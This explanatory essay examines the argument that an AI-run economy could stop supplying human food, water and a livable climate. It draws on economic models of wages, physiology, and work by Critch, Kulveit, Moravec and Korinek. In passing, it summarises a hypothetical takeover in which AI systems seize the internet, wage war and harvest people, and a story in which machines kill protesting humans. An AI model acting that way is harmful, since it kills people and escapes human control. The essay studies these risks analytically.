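# Why an economy run by AI systems might stop meeting human survival needs

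## The argument and where it comes from

In an AI-run economy, AI systems and the machines they direct do nearly all the work and make most decisions about production and investment. Several economists and AI researchers have argued that such an economy could grow fast and still stop supplying what people need to live. People need food, fresh water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, and machines can do without most of these. They argue that this could happen without anyone wishing people harm. Farms would close because another use of the land paid better, and the people who ate the food grown there would have no money to keep them open.

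No economy is run by AI systems yet. That would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every job a person can do, and robots to do the physical work.

Most people today buy their food with wages, either their own or those of someone who supports them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts consumer spending in the United States at around 70% of GDP and labour's share of GDP at around 60%, a share that has hardly changed in over a century. Firms need workers, workers have wages to spend, and so firms make things that workers want. The paper calls this a form of alignment, meaning the degree to which a system, whether an AI model or a whole economy, satisfies what people want. It argues that the economy's alignment depends on its need for human labour, and that people overlook this because they have never seen an economy without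 that need.

### Some economic terms

Effective demand means wanting something and having the money to pay for it, and sellers respond only to this kind of demand. A hungry person with no money, for example, adds nothing to a baker's sales.

Subsistence is the least that a person must consume to survive. A labourer lives at subsistence when their pay buys just enough rice, water and shelter to keep them fit for work the next morning. Economists sometimes also use the word for the electricity and repairs that a machine needs to keep running.

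The marginal product of a worker or a machine is the extra output from adding one more, and in a competitive market it sets the pay. If one more picker brings in ten extra crates of apples a day, the grower will pay that picker up to the value of ten crates.

Rent is income from owning a fixed factor, an input such as land whose supply nobody can increase. A family that leases its field to a solar company collects rent whether or not anyone in the family works.

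A person whose marginal product is worth less than the cost of subsistence cannot live from work. That person needs income from property, such as rent, or support from someone who has such income.

### The five premises

The argument has five premises. After each comes the title of the section that tests it.

1. Machines need different things from people, so an economy can keep its machines in good order while people go short. See *What people and machines need to keep running*.
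2. People lose the income that makes the economy serve them, because machines do their jobs for less than it costs a person to live. See *Whether human work would still pay for food*.
3. The economy can carry on without people as buyers, since machines and the firms that run them also use up goods. See *Whether an economy can run without human buyers*.
4. Resources then move to machine use, and the environment changes in ways that machines tolerate and people do not. See *How land, energy and water could move from human to machine use* and *How the climate and air could become unfit for people*.
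5. Nothing stops the process: people do not own enough to live on, AI systems do not choose to keep people alive, and governments do not step in. See *Whether ownership and public income would keep people fed*, *Whether AI systems would choose to keep people alive* and *Whether people would notice and stop the decline*.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If people kept their wages, perhaps in jobs where customers insist on a human being, they could go on paying for food. If firms needed human customers, they would have a reason to keep those customers able to pay. The premise about resources is needed because a machine-only economy, in which machines produce goods that only machines use, could exist without harming people. Those with no place in it could farm and trade among themselves, much as they did before, if they kept the land, the water and a tolerable climate. The last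 premise combines three claims, and a critic has to refute only one of them, because broad ownership, benevolent AI systems or a competent government might each be enough to feed everybody.

### A story of unintentional omnicide

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells the whole sequence as a short story. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and they sort the possible cases by who, if anyone, intends to kill: states, institutions, individuals, AI systems, or nobody. The following story illustrates the case in which nobody intends to kill.

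In 2026 large language models take over business correspondence in many sectors, and customers who reach a human get upset and ask for a machine. From 2027 humanoid robots do laundry, accounting and deliveries. They become cheap enough that middle-class professionals need one to keep up, and they make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures on the streets of big cities. The robots listen patiently and keep secrets, and many people come to think of them as friends.

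By 2028 or 2029 the public is arguing over whether robots are sentient and whether owning one is slavery. Many of the robots argue that they are sentient, because people have trained or asked them to. More and more jurisdictions grant certain robots legal rights comparable to those of humans. Meanwhile, politicians promise, more or less openly, to approve whatever their AI advisers recommend, and measurable parts of the economy improve. Some countries then let AI systems run for office, and some ban the ownership of sufficiently intelligent robots.

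In one scenario, fleets of unionized robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They pledge to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon outperform people at almost every remaining job and become the world's main producers and consumers. Humans become a minority of buyers and voters, and the only ones who still matter economically are the tiny fraction who own robots in places that allow it. Stock indices rise as industries in which robots serve robots grow.

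Then farming begins to fail as a business because, in one region after another, solar panels and other machine infrastructure earn more than crops on the same land. Food runs short, and in some regions worsening pollution poisons people but doesn't harm machines. People protest, but they have no money or votes. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Within a few years of farming being abandoned worldwide, most of the remaining humans have died from starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

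The years from 2026 to 2030 are part of the story, not a forecast. Critch and Tsimerman say they do not present the events as inevitable. They say they wrote the stories for people who hear warnings of extinction from AI and ask, "But how?"

The story works well as an illustration, but it depends on some of its steps more than it seems to. Legal personhood for robots removes two obstacles, since robots that own themselves do not enrich human owners, and robots that vote can outnumber human voters. If robots remained property, the story would need another way past both. The pledges to charity are also hard to reconcile with the outcome, because robots that give away their earnings could presumably buy food for the hungry, and Critch and Tsimerman do not explain why none of the money goes there. The story also includes some deliberate killing. They class the outcome as unintentional because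 the mass death comes from pollution and the loss of farming, and nobody set out to cause it.

### Earlier versions

The core of the idea is at least thirty years old. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined robots running food production and manufacturing while people made a living by amusing and serving one another. He saw a flaw in this arrangement. A service economy works today because people in farming and industry spend their wages on services, but robots would not. Money would accumulate in the robot industries, and in what he called "the ridiculous extreme" robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody had the money to buy. Moravec thought this picture was incomplete, because shareholders would still collect and spend dividends.

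Moravec's book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999) describes a harsher mechanism. He compares people with the marsupials of South America, which northern mammals almost wiped out within a few thousand years of the Panama land bridge forming. In a completely free market, he writes, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". People who could not afford the necessities of life would die out. Joy (2000) quoted the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in *Wired* magazine.

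Moravec's 1999 version of the argument makes the problem harder to solve with handouts. In his 1993 version, essentials get cheaper and people go without only because they have no income, so a modest handout would let them buy the goods sitting in warehouses. In the 1999 version, essentials become expensive because robots bid for the resources needed to produce them, and a handout would have to rise with those bids.

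Moravec did not expect this to happen soon. He added that real markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax robot industries and keep people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while". The Futurist (1999), reviewing the book, opened with his prospect of a long and idyllic retirement for humanity, possibly from 2050. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was gloomier. He quoted the passage alongside one by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, which describes people drifting into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but found some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski's passage is relevant to the last premise because people that dependent on machines cannot easily act against them.

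The economist Anton Korinek treated the idea formally and, in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), named it after Thomas Malthus, who held that population tends to grow until it reaches the limit of the food supply. Later that year, in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek used a model that treats both people and machines as entities that absorb resources and supply work to argue that a machine-only economy is feasible. He argued that the danger to humanity comes from the scarcity of inputs that nobody can reproduce, such as land or energy. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business for *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, where he also warned that most people would fall below subsistence without corrective action. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income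 Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz find that under plausible conditions taxes could compensate those who would otherwise lose, even where machines come to dominate human labour.

In 2024 Critch named the process industrial dehumanization. Companies automate one industry after another until the automated industries can together sustain an economy that neither employs nor serves people. To explain why people would let this happen, Critch predicted that between 1% and 10% of humanity would tolerate the change and gain power from it until machines replaced them too. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, were comfortable with human extinction if it served other goals. This is in some tension with the later account in which nobody intends anyone's death, although people can accept an outcome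 without aiming for it.

Critch's estimates add up to an 85% chance of human extinction. He gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave another 50% to the slower route, in which people survive the arrival of AGI, gradually cede control of the Earth to it, and then die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He put most of that 50% on the years from 2030 to 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050.

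These numbers are Critch's own judgement. He gave reasons for them but no calculation, and he asked readers to treat them as a forecast he hoped they would change. He was also more confident in the slower route than his figure for it suggests. That route is open only in the 65% of cases where people survive the first AGI systems, and within those cases his figure implies a probability of about 77%. For five premises all to hold with that probability, each would need to be about 95% likely given the ones before it. They could be somewhat less likely if part of his figure comes from armed conflict, which is not among the five premises.

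Kulveit and colleagues published the argument in January 2025 without giving a probability. They call the wider process gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in each. The extreme case is absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. They suggest that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or that firms might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. People might also lose the ability to follow or influence economic decisions at all.

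### How it differs from AI takeover and from unemployment

Most writing about extinction from AI concerns a takeover, in which an AI system with goals its makers did not intend behaves well for a time, then abruptly gains an advantage that nobody can reverse. Critch and Tsimerman also describe a takeover, in which AI systems seize the internet, win a war with the help of human allies, build their own economy and finally harvest the living world, including people, for materials and fuel. The slow route does not require a revolt, because a perfectly obedient AI system will cover a wheat field with solar panels if its owner asks for the most profitable use of the land. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

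One reader of Critch's 2024 forecast doubted that the two routes can be separated so neatly. The reader argued that machines capable of running a whole economy would probably also make much faster ways of killing everyone available, and that these would cause extinction first. Critch agreed about any extinction completed within ten years. His slower route covered the decades after that, and he counted it only if no loss of control had happened first.

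The worry about unemployment is older and narrower than the argument about survival needs. Past machines made workers more productive or took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and displaced workers could in time move to other jobs. Even pessimists about jobs usually assume that shops will still have food and that the problem is getting people the money to buy it. The argument about survival needs adds that almost nobody's labour would be worth a living wage, and that machines would compete for the land, energy and water used to produce food. Without that competition, people who owned shares or received a public income could remain comfortable while losing their say over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Whether they would also go hungry depends a good deal on how much machines need those same resources.

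## What people and machines need to keep running

Korinek's comparison of food with electricity helps test the first premise, that machines and people need different things. UNHCR's *Emergency food assistance standard*, which the United Nations refugee agency uses to plan rations, sets a minimum of 2,100 calories per person per day, or about 100 watts averaged over 24 hours. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI since 2022, draws up to 700 watts, about as much as seven people.

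A chip can run on electricity from a dam, a gas turbine or a solar panel, but a person has to get their 100 watts from food. UNHCR specifies that 50–60% of that energy should come from carbohydrates, 15–20% from protein and 30% from fat, and that the food should also provide vitamins and minerals.

The table compares the two lists. It gives human heat limits as wet-bulb temperatures, which combine heat and humidity to show whether sweating can still cool the body.

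| Need | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 2,100 calories of food a day | Electricity from any source, up to 700 watts for one H100 chip |
| Water | 2.5 to 3 litres a day for drinking and food, about 15 litres with cooking and washing | Water for some cooling systems; ultrapure water for chipmaking, of which a large plant can use ten million litres a day |
| Air | About 0.8 kg of oxygen a day | No oxygen for electronics, though damp or dirty air corrodes them |
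| Rest | Seven or more hours of sleep a night | None, apart from stops for charging and repair |
| Temperature | In humid air, at most 35 °C wet-bulb in theory and about 31–32 °C in tests on volunteers | 18–27 °C recommended for air entering servers; −40 to 85 °C for industrial parts; −55 to 125 °C for military parts |
| Upkeep | Medicines, shelter and care | Spare parts, new chips, and metals such as copper and aluminium |

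The water figures for people come from the Sphere Handbook, a manual that humanitarian agencies share. ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommends the range given for servers. The industrial and military ranges are customary grades in the electronics trade for single components. A whole robot tolerates a narrower range because it also contains grease, seals and a battery. Most lithium batteries, for example, should not be charged below freezing or much above 45 °C.

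### How much heat a person can survive

A resting body turns its food into roughly 100 watts of heat and has to get rid of it. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, writes the balance as

S = M ± R ± C ± K − E

Here S is the heat the body stores and M is the heat it produces. R, C and K are the heat it gains or loses through radiation, moving air and direct contact, and E is the heat that evaporating sweat carries away. Body temperature holds steady when S is zero. In air hotter than the skin, R and C usually add heat, so evaporation has to remove nearly all the excess heat. A person can cope as long as they need less evaporation than the surrounding air allows. Humid air allows little evaporation, and sweat that drips off before it evaporates hardly cools the skin.

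A wet-bulb thermometer, which has a wet cloth around its bulb, shows how far evaporation can cool things in a given place. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed in 2010 that people could not survive six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, a limit that *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* describes as one of the most cited. Skin is at about 35 °C, so in such air even a soaked body in the shade cannot shed its heat. The calculation's assumptions favor survival because, as *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* points out, they describe a healthy adult of average size who is unclothed, at rest and fully used to heat.

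Experiments on volunteers have since found lower limits. In *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (2021), Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues had young adults do light activity, about as strenuous as daily chores, in hot conditions to find the point at which the body could no longer hold its temperature steady. All of the volunteers reached that point below 35 °C wet-bulb. The average limit was 30.55 °C in humid air and lower still in hot, dry air, at between 25 °C and 28 °C according to Bohn's report of the results. The volunteers sweated about as much in dry air as in humid air, but Vecellio and colleagues found that the hotter, dry air heated them faster than the sweat could cool them.

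Body temperature starts to climb at these limits, but a person can survive for some hours beyond them. Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) tested how long in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*. They first found the limit for each of 12 volunteers, which averaged about 32.3 °C wet-bulb. Each volunteer then returned for two sessions of up to nine hours, one at about 33.7 °C and one at about 30.9 °C. In the hotter session, which the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance* describes as 42 °C at 57% humidity, body temperature kept rising and many volunteers could not finish. Meade and colleagues projected that body temperature would reach 40.2 °C, which is associated with heat stroke, within ten hours. In the cooler session, it rose so slowly that reaching 40.2 °C would take more than a day. A cooler night would therefore help a great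 deal at 31 °C wet-bulb but might come too late at 34 °C.

*Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults* reports that older adults lost control of their body temperature in milder conditions than young adults did, in every environment tested. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* uses a model to estimate that, in very dry air (10% humidity), older adults in the shade would not survive six hours above 46.4 °C. The 35 °C rule implies that they could last that long at more than 60 °C. The 46.4 °C limit is a calculation, since testing it on people would be unethical.

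*Simplicity lacks robustness* also notes that buildings and machinery let people live in places that would otherwise be too hot for them. An air conditioner can keep a home cool enough where the climate no longer does, but survival then depends on having money for electricity, which a person without wages may lack.

### What heat does to machines

Heat is a problem for machines too. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the owner has to pay for fans, pumps or chillers to remove it. Parts that run hot also fail sooner. A common rule of thumb is that each 10 °C rise halves the life of an electronic part, although the true figure varies a lot between parts. In July 2022, when London passed 40 °C for the first time on record, cooling failures led Google and Oracle to shut down some of their servers there.

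Some data centres, like people, cool themselves by evaporating water, so the wet-bulb temperature limits both. But a chip can work at 70 °C or more, so air or water at 40 °C can still cool it, whereas a human body has to stay near 37 °C. Weather that kills people within hours may therefore add only a few per cent to a data centre's power bill, if its cooling was designed for such weather.

Machine owners would therefore have some reason to prefer a cool planet, but buying bigger chillers could often cost them less than protecting the climate. Their machines might also help warm the planet (see *How the climate and air could become unfit for people*).

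### Three kinds of need

The items in the table would stop meeting people's needs in different ways, so it helps to sort them by who else wants them and whether anyone pays for them.

Only people need crops and medicines. A robot has no use for insulin, so if patients run out of money, the factory that makes it loses its customers. The factory may close while some patients can still pay, because a few buyers cannot cover its fixed costs. This can happen even if nobody competes with people for insulin. A grant to the patients would fix it, as it would in the case of the full warehouses that Moravec imagined in 1993.

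People and machines both need land, energy and, in many places, fresh water. A grant helps people less in getting these resources, because the owners of machines may outbid them, as in Moravec's 1999 book. The danger also depends on how easily people and machines can use something else. A data centre can switch from evaporating water to cooling with air, though this uses more electricity, but nobody can live for long on less than a few litres of water a day.

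Nobody sells outdoor temperature or clean outdoor air. A factory that pollutes the air imposes a cost on its neighbours that the price of its products does not include, which economists call an externality. Well-paid people can buy air conditioners and filters, but they still suffer from the pollution, and paying them more does not clean the air. The usual remedies are taxes and rules that make the polluter bear the cost.

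A wheat field is vulnerable in three ways: only people and their animals eat the wheat, a solar company may want the land, and the crop needs weather that farmers can't control. The argument's premises also matter more for some needs than for others. If people kept their incomes, they could continue to buy insulin, but the climate could still become intolerable.

### Working without sleep

Machines do not tire, which makes their work cheaper. A person with a full-time job works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. If a $50,000 robot lasted five years and worked the same hours, its purchase price would come to about $4.80 per hour of work. Running it for 90% of all hours would lower that to about $1.30. The saving is larger if the robot would have become obsolete anyway than if constant use wears it out sooner.

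Fatigue also lowers the quality of human work. A tired driver makes mistakes, so firms limit shifts and pay for rest breaks. Machines that work around the clock would put pressure on wages in any job where they could do the same task (see *Whether human work would still pay for food*).

Machines' ability to work without sleep does not by itself threaten the food supply. A combine harvester that can work through the night brings in a crop before the rain arrives, and food gets cheaper. This ability would harm people's diets only if it reduced their incomes by more than they saved on food, or made using land for machines so profitable that farms closed.

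### Who keeps the machines running

Today's machines also need people. Workers mine the copper, repair the substations and replace the failed servers, and these workers have to eat. The Darden School of Business reported a sign of this dependence in Korinek's work. As technology companies spent heavily on machines, including $20 billion on server farms in 2018, he saw the price of specialized labour rise along with the price of everything else useful to the machines.

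Automation has gone furthest in repetitive work. The mining company Rio Tinto began using driverless trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia in 2008 and driverless ore trains in 2018. Staff in Perth, well over a thousand kilometres away, supervise the vehicles, and crews at the mines service them. In modern chip plants, carriers on overhead rails move silicon wafers between tools with hardly any human handling, but technicians install, adjust and repair the tools. The most advanced tools, made by the Dutch company ASML, need ASML's engineers to keep them working.

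Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has used robots to build robots in a factory that could run unattended for up to 30 days. People still supplied the materials and returned to do the maintenance. Repair is harder to automate than production because a production line repeats the same movements, while a mechanic may have to reach behind a pipe to find a leaking seal. By 2025, carmakers and warehouse companies were testing humanoid robots, mostly on simpler jobs such as loading parts and moving bins.

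Nobody has yet demonstrated a chain of mines, smelters, chip plants and repair shops that keeps running without people. Progress in software is little evidence of when that might change, since a person or robot still has to unbolt a faulty pump after an AI model diagnoses it. There is also no standard measure of how much of the chain runs without human labor, and any date for when machines could run all of it is a guess.

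This is a strong objection if the premise is meant to describe the present. An economy that let its miners and technicians starve would soon lose its machines. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* similarly argues that industry has had some reason not to ruin the natural world, because the people who run it need that world to live. An AI-run economy would have the same reason to protect the natural world as long as its machines depended on human crews.

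However, this protection covers only as many people as the machines need. Suppose one person in fifty worked to keep machines running and each supported three others. Firms would then have a commercial reason to keep about 8% of humanity alive, plus the farmers, doctors and builders who served them. Everyone else would need another source of income. Machines would also need fewer people as robots took over repair jobs, so many people could lose this protection well before machines became fully self-sufficient.

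### Whether machine needs would decide what is valuable

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, draws a much stronger conclusion from the difference in needs, as does Remmelt Ellen, who has written up Landry's reasoning for readers interested in AI safety. They argue that once machines could sustain themselves, the machines' needs would come to define what counts as valuable in the economy.

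Landry and Ellen start from the human economy, which they say rests on the need for food, water, air and a bearable climate. Money stands for the materials and energy that people use to meet those needs. In a machine economy, robots and data centres would exchange materials, energy and work with one another, and whatever kept them running and multiplying would take the place that food has now. People could try to earn a living by working, but Landry and Ellen think people would have nothing to offer, because machines would be stronger and think faster, and people would have no part in producing new machines.

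In *The Control Problem* (2023), Ellen compares the temperatures that machines and people need. Making chips involves melting silicon at more than 1,400 °C, and computing works best in extreme cold, while a human body always has to stay near room temperature. Ellen concludes that the conditions machines and people need hardly overlap, and that a growing population of machines would gradually change the planet to suit its own needs.

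The example does not support that conclusion well. The molten silicon sits inside a furnace, just as molten steel does in towns where people live, and the rooms that house chipmaking tools are usually kept at about 21 °C. Ellen also stresses that hardware is chemically stable at the temperatures and pressures where people live. If so, finished machines tolerate the full human range and could work on a planet that suited people, but they would have little need to keep it that way. Ellen accepts that temperature can be controlled locally and puts more weight on the countless other conditions that no control system could track.

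In the comments on *The Control Problem*, a reader agreed that people would be in trouble if an AI landlord replaced their town with a giant chip plant, but said this wasn't logically necessary. The reader suggested that machines could use the rest of the solar system or live in symbiosis with biological life. Ellen replied that the argument is about side effects, which machines don't have to plan and which would persist if they happened to help machines spread. *Whether AI systems would choose to keep people alive* covers whether AI systems that cared about people could resist that kind of selection.

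These claims rest on argument, because nobody has observed a self-sufficient population of machines. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which takes its title from Ellen and Landry's name for the theory, applies the theory only to machine systems complete enough to sustain themselves. Ellen left the formal reasoning out of *The Control Problem* to keep it short. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped to edit, sets out the theory in nine steps and claims only that it is plausible.

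Landry and Ellen also move quickly from what a machine needs to what an economy produces, but a need becomes effective demand only when there is money behind it. A data centre gets its electricity today because its owner pays the bill, usually with money from customers who are human or who sell to humans. For the machines' own needs to determine what the economy produces, that money would have to come from somewhere else.

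## Whether human work would still pay for food

A labourer can go hungry because nobody will hire them, or because the price of rice triples while their wage stays the same. The argument's second premise is that AGI would leave nearly everyone unable to earn enough to buy food.

### Famine and income

The economist Amartya Sen studied failures of this kind in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). He asked what each group could obtain with what it owned and could sell, which he called its entitlement. In a text published by FAO, the United Nations food agency, he explains that what people can buy depends on their income, which depends on whether someone will buy their goods, services or labour. He argues that people can therefore starve in a country that has enough food for everyone.

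Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. Wartime spending had driven up prices in Bengal, then under British rule. Many workers in Calcutta had rising pay or subsidised rations, but in the countryside a day's earnings bought farm labourers and fishermen less and less rice. Sen estimated that Bengal had at least 9% more food per head in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. *Poverty and Famines* also covers Ethiopia in 1972–74, the Sahel, and Bangladesh in 1974. According to *Sen (1981): Poverty and Famines*, a summary of the book, he used these cases to attack the assumption that famines must be caused by a fall in the food available per head.

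Sen's critics think Bengal's food supply fell much further than he claimed. History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* points out that even in normal years the province grew barely enough rice for subsistence, and that people argued about the size of the shortfall in the late 1942 harvest almost from the start. The historian Mark Tauger blamed the shortfall on brown spot, a fungal disease, and cited evidence from rice research stations. Sen answered that two stations could not represent a province of 27 districts, and Tauger accused him of misrepresenting the evidence. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody carried out a sample survey of Bengal's rice until after the famine, and the official crop estimates may have been wrong by a fifth or more.

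*Famines and Economics*, a short comment on Sen's book, argues that a fall in the food supply can cause a famine, but that famines can also happen without such a fall. The argument about AI depends only on the second claim. Even if Tauger is right about the harvest, landless labourers in Bengal starved far more often than landowners did, because they had only their work to exchange for rice. The comparison with AGI is limited, because Bengal's labourers lost their buying power for a year or two, whereas AGI might permanently reduce the value of human work.

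### How AGI could push wages below subsistence

In January 2025 the researcher Matthew Barnett set out how this might happen in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He starts from a standard formula for what an economy produces:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ

Y is output and A is the level of technology. L is the amount of labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land or any other fixed factor. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. The marginal product of labour, and so the wage, is:

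wage = a A Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ Wᶜ

Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as L grows, unless something else grows too. An AI system that can do any job counts as labour in this formula, and Barnett thinks the number of such systems could grow as fast as factories can make chips and robots. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous project with slow permitting. Many new workers would have to share the existing railways and factories, so each would add little output.

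Barnett calls this first version imprecise, because AI systems would also build railways and factories. In his fuller version, labour and capital grow together and only the fixed factor stays the same. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour (a), 0.3 for capital (b) and 0.1 for the fixed factor (c). If labour alone grew a thousandfold, wages would fall by 94%. If capital also grew a thousandfold, wages would fall by only half, and technology that doubled productivity would return them to their original level.

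In the same example, the wage falls by half when measured in goods in general, but it falls much further when measured in land, which is needed to grow food. Output and the rent on each hectare both rise about 500-fold, so pay that once rented a hectare would now rent ten square metres. Better technology of the general kind in the formula would not help, because it raises rents as much as wages. Workers might still be able to afford phones and furniture, but they could afford food only if farmers learned to grow it on far less land. Bengal's labourers similarly depended on how much rice a day's pay would buy.

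Barnett accepts that AGI would speed up invention, which could keep wages rising for many years, but he does not think this can last. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would, over 30,000 years, multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, he expects scarce land and energy to hold down wages, as scarce farmland did before the Industrial Revolution.

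In that earlier economy, wages had a floor. If pay fell below subsistence, workers died, and the resulting labor shortage raised pay again. Machines would remove this floor, because their owners would keep adding them as long as each one's work earned enough to cover its electricity and upkeep. Barnett expects those costs to end up below the cost of keeping a person alive to do the same work. Chips like the H100 draw more power than a person, so whether he is right depends on how much work each chip can do.

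Barnett guesses that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and about a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. These numbers are his own judgement, not results of the formula, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and distrust of AI in management and government. They cover only wages. Barnett thinks most people could live comfortably on investments, welfare or charity (see *Whether ownership and public income would keep people fed*), and Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take the same view in *Life after work*.

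### A rise in wages, then a collapse

Wages could rise for a long time before falling. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to perform them, from very little for adding a column of numbers to a lot for walking over rough ground. As computing improves, machines can do increasingly hard tasks. The tasks depend on one another, as in a restaurant, where hiring another waiter helps little if there is no cook.

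In this model, automation raises wages at first. Machines take over the easy tasks and people concentrate on the rest, where their work is scarce and valuable. Later, too few of those tasks remain to employ everyone. Some people then have to do the same tasks as machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine instead.

The turning point depends on how much capital the economy has relative to labour. If the amounts are equal, wages reach the machine level once machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, wages reach that level once machines can do 10 of every 11 tasks. In one such case, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%, so decades of rising wages would be poor evidence that wages would not fall later.

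Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. The economy goes on to grow by 18% a year.
- If full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves some tasks that machines never master, wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

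The wage collapse in these simulations is a fall of nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 units to 0.5 with the values that Korinek and Suh use. In a rich country that would ruin many households, but a single worker could still buy food at today's prices. The economist Philip Trammell objects that the final wage depends on an arbitrary choice in how the formula changes as machines become perfect substitutes for people. He reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for that choice.

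The outlook is worse when Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income. Even in the slowest of the four futures, wages then peak after about ten years and fall to the machine level after about 25. With the same values for saving and wear as before, they would end at 0.14 units instead of 0.5. Without a fixed factor, wages could keep growing as long as there were enough tasks that machines couldn't do, but with a fixed factor, having those tasks no longer ensures that wages grow.

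### Higher pay but a vanishing share

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more optimistic about pay. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He calls some kinds of work, such as producing energy and feeding people, bottlenecks because the economy can't keep growing without more of them. Other kinds, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, are supplementary, and the economy can keep growing without more of them. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

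A worker in this economy earns what the computing needed to replace them is worth. If the computing needed to replace a plumber could earn $200 a day elsewhere, the plumber can charge $200 a day. People whose work nobody has automated earn less than the cost of automating it, because otherwise someone would automate it. Pay therefore eventually stops growing, while output grows with computing power.

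As a result, labour's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can now perform about 10²¹ operations a second and might one day reach 10⁵⁴, against 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. In *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2020) also derive a share that shrinks to zero if robots can be used to produce more robots. But pay can hold steady while labour's share shrinks. If total wages stayed at 60 while output rose from 100 to 6,000, labour's share would drop from 60% to 1%.

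Restrepo uses a thought experiment to show that average pay would not fall. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce exactly what they did before AGI. In a competitive economy people already work where they add the most, so the move cannot raise total output. Before the move, the workers must therefore have been adding and earning at least as much as they would produce in the zone.

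This protects the average worker but not everyone. Restrepo expects some people's pay to drop abruptly if better software arrives suddenly while computing is plentiful, as machines become able to do the last task that only those people could do.

The thought experiment also leaves out the fields and water that the people in the zone would need. Restrepo acknowledges that the "logic breaks down" if the economy relies on other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AI economy. He replies that AI would help to increase the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, wages and land rents taken together would still rise, and people own the land just as they own their labour. The second reply holds for people as a group, but a labourer without land would receive none of the rent. Most of the people who starved in Bengal were landless labourers.

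### Why the models disagree

The disagreement is mainly about which inputs are scarce.

| Model | Scarce inputs | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett for Epoch AI | Ordinary capital at first, later land and energy | May rise for years, then fall below human subsistence |
| Korinek and Suh, main version | Human labour, until machines can do most tasks | Rise, then fall to what a machine earns |
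| Korinek and Suh, with a fixed factor | Minerals or other matter | Fall further, even if some tasks are never automated |
| Restrepo | Computing power and human skill | Average stays at or above its level before AGI |

Trammell explains why the fixed factor matters. In an economy where doubling labour and capital doubles output, even a robot that replaces workers perfectly need not lower what their wages can buy. Many people expect otherwise, reasoning that nobody will pay them a decent wage if a robot can do the job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. If a robot costs $1.30 an hour, like the one in the previous section, an employer would pay a person little more than that for the same work. But cheap robots would make most goods cheaper too, so $1.30 might buy a great deal. Wages lose purchasing power if adding robots leaves each one with less land or energy to work with.

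Trammell considers this crowding weak for now, because payments for natural resources make up a small share of output. That is a good reason to doubt that scarce land will sharply lower wages soon. It is weaker evidence about a much larger economy, where the share going to land and energy could rise if machines could not easily do without them.

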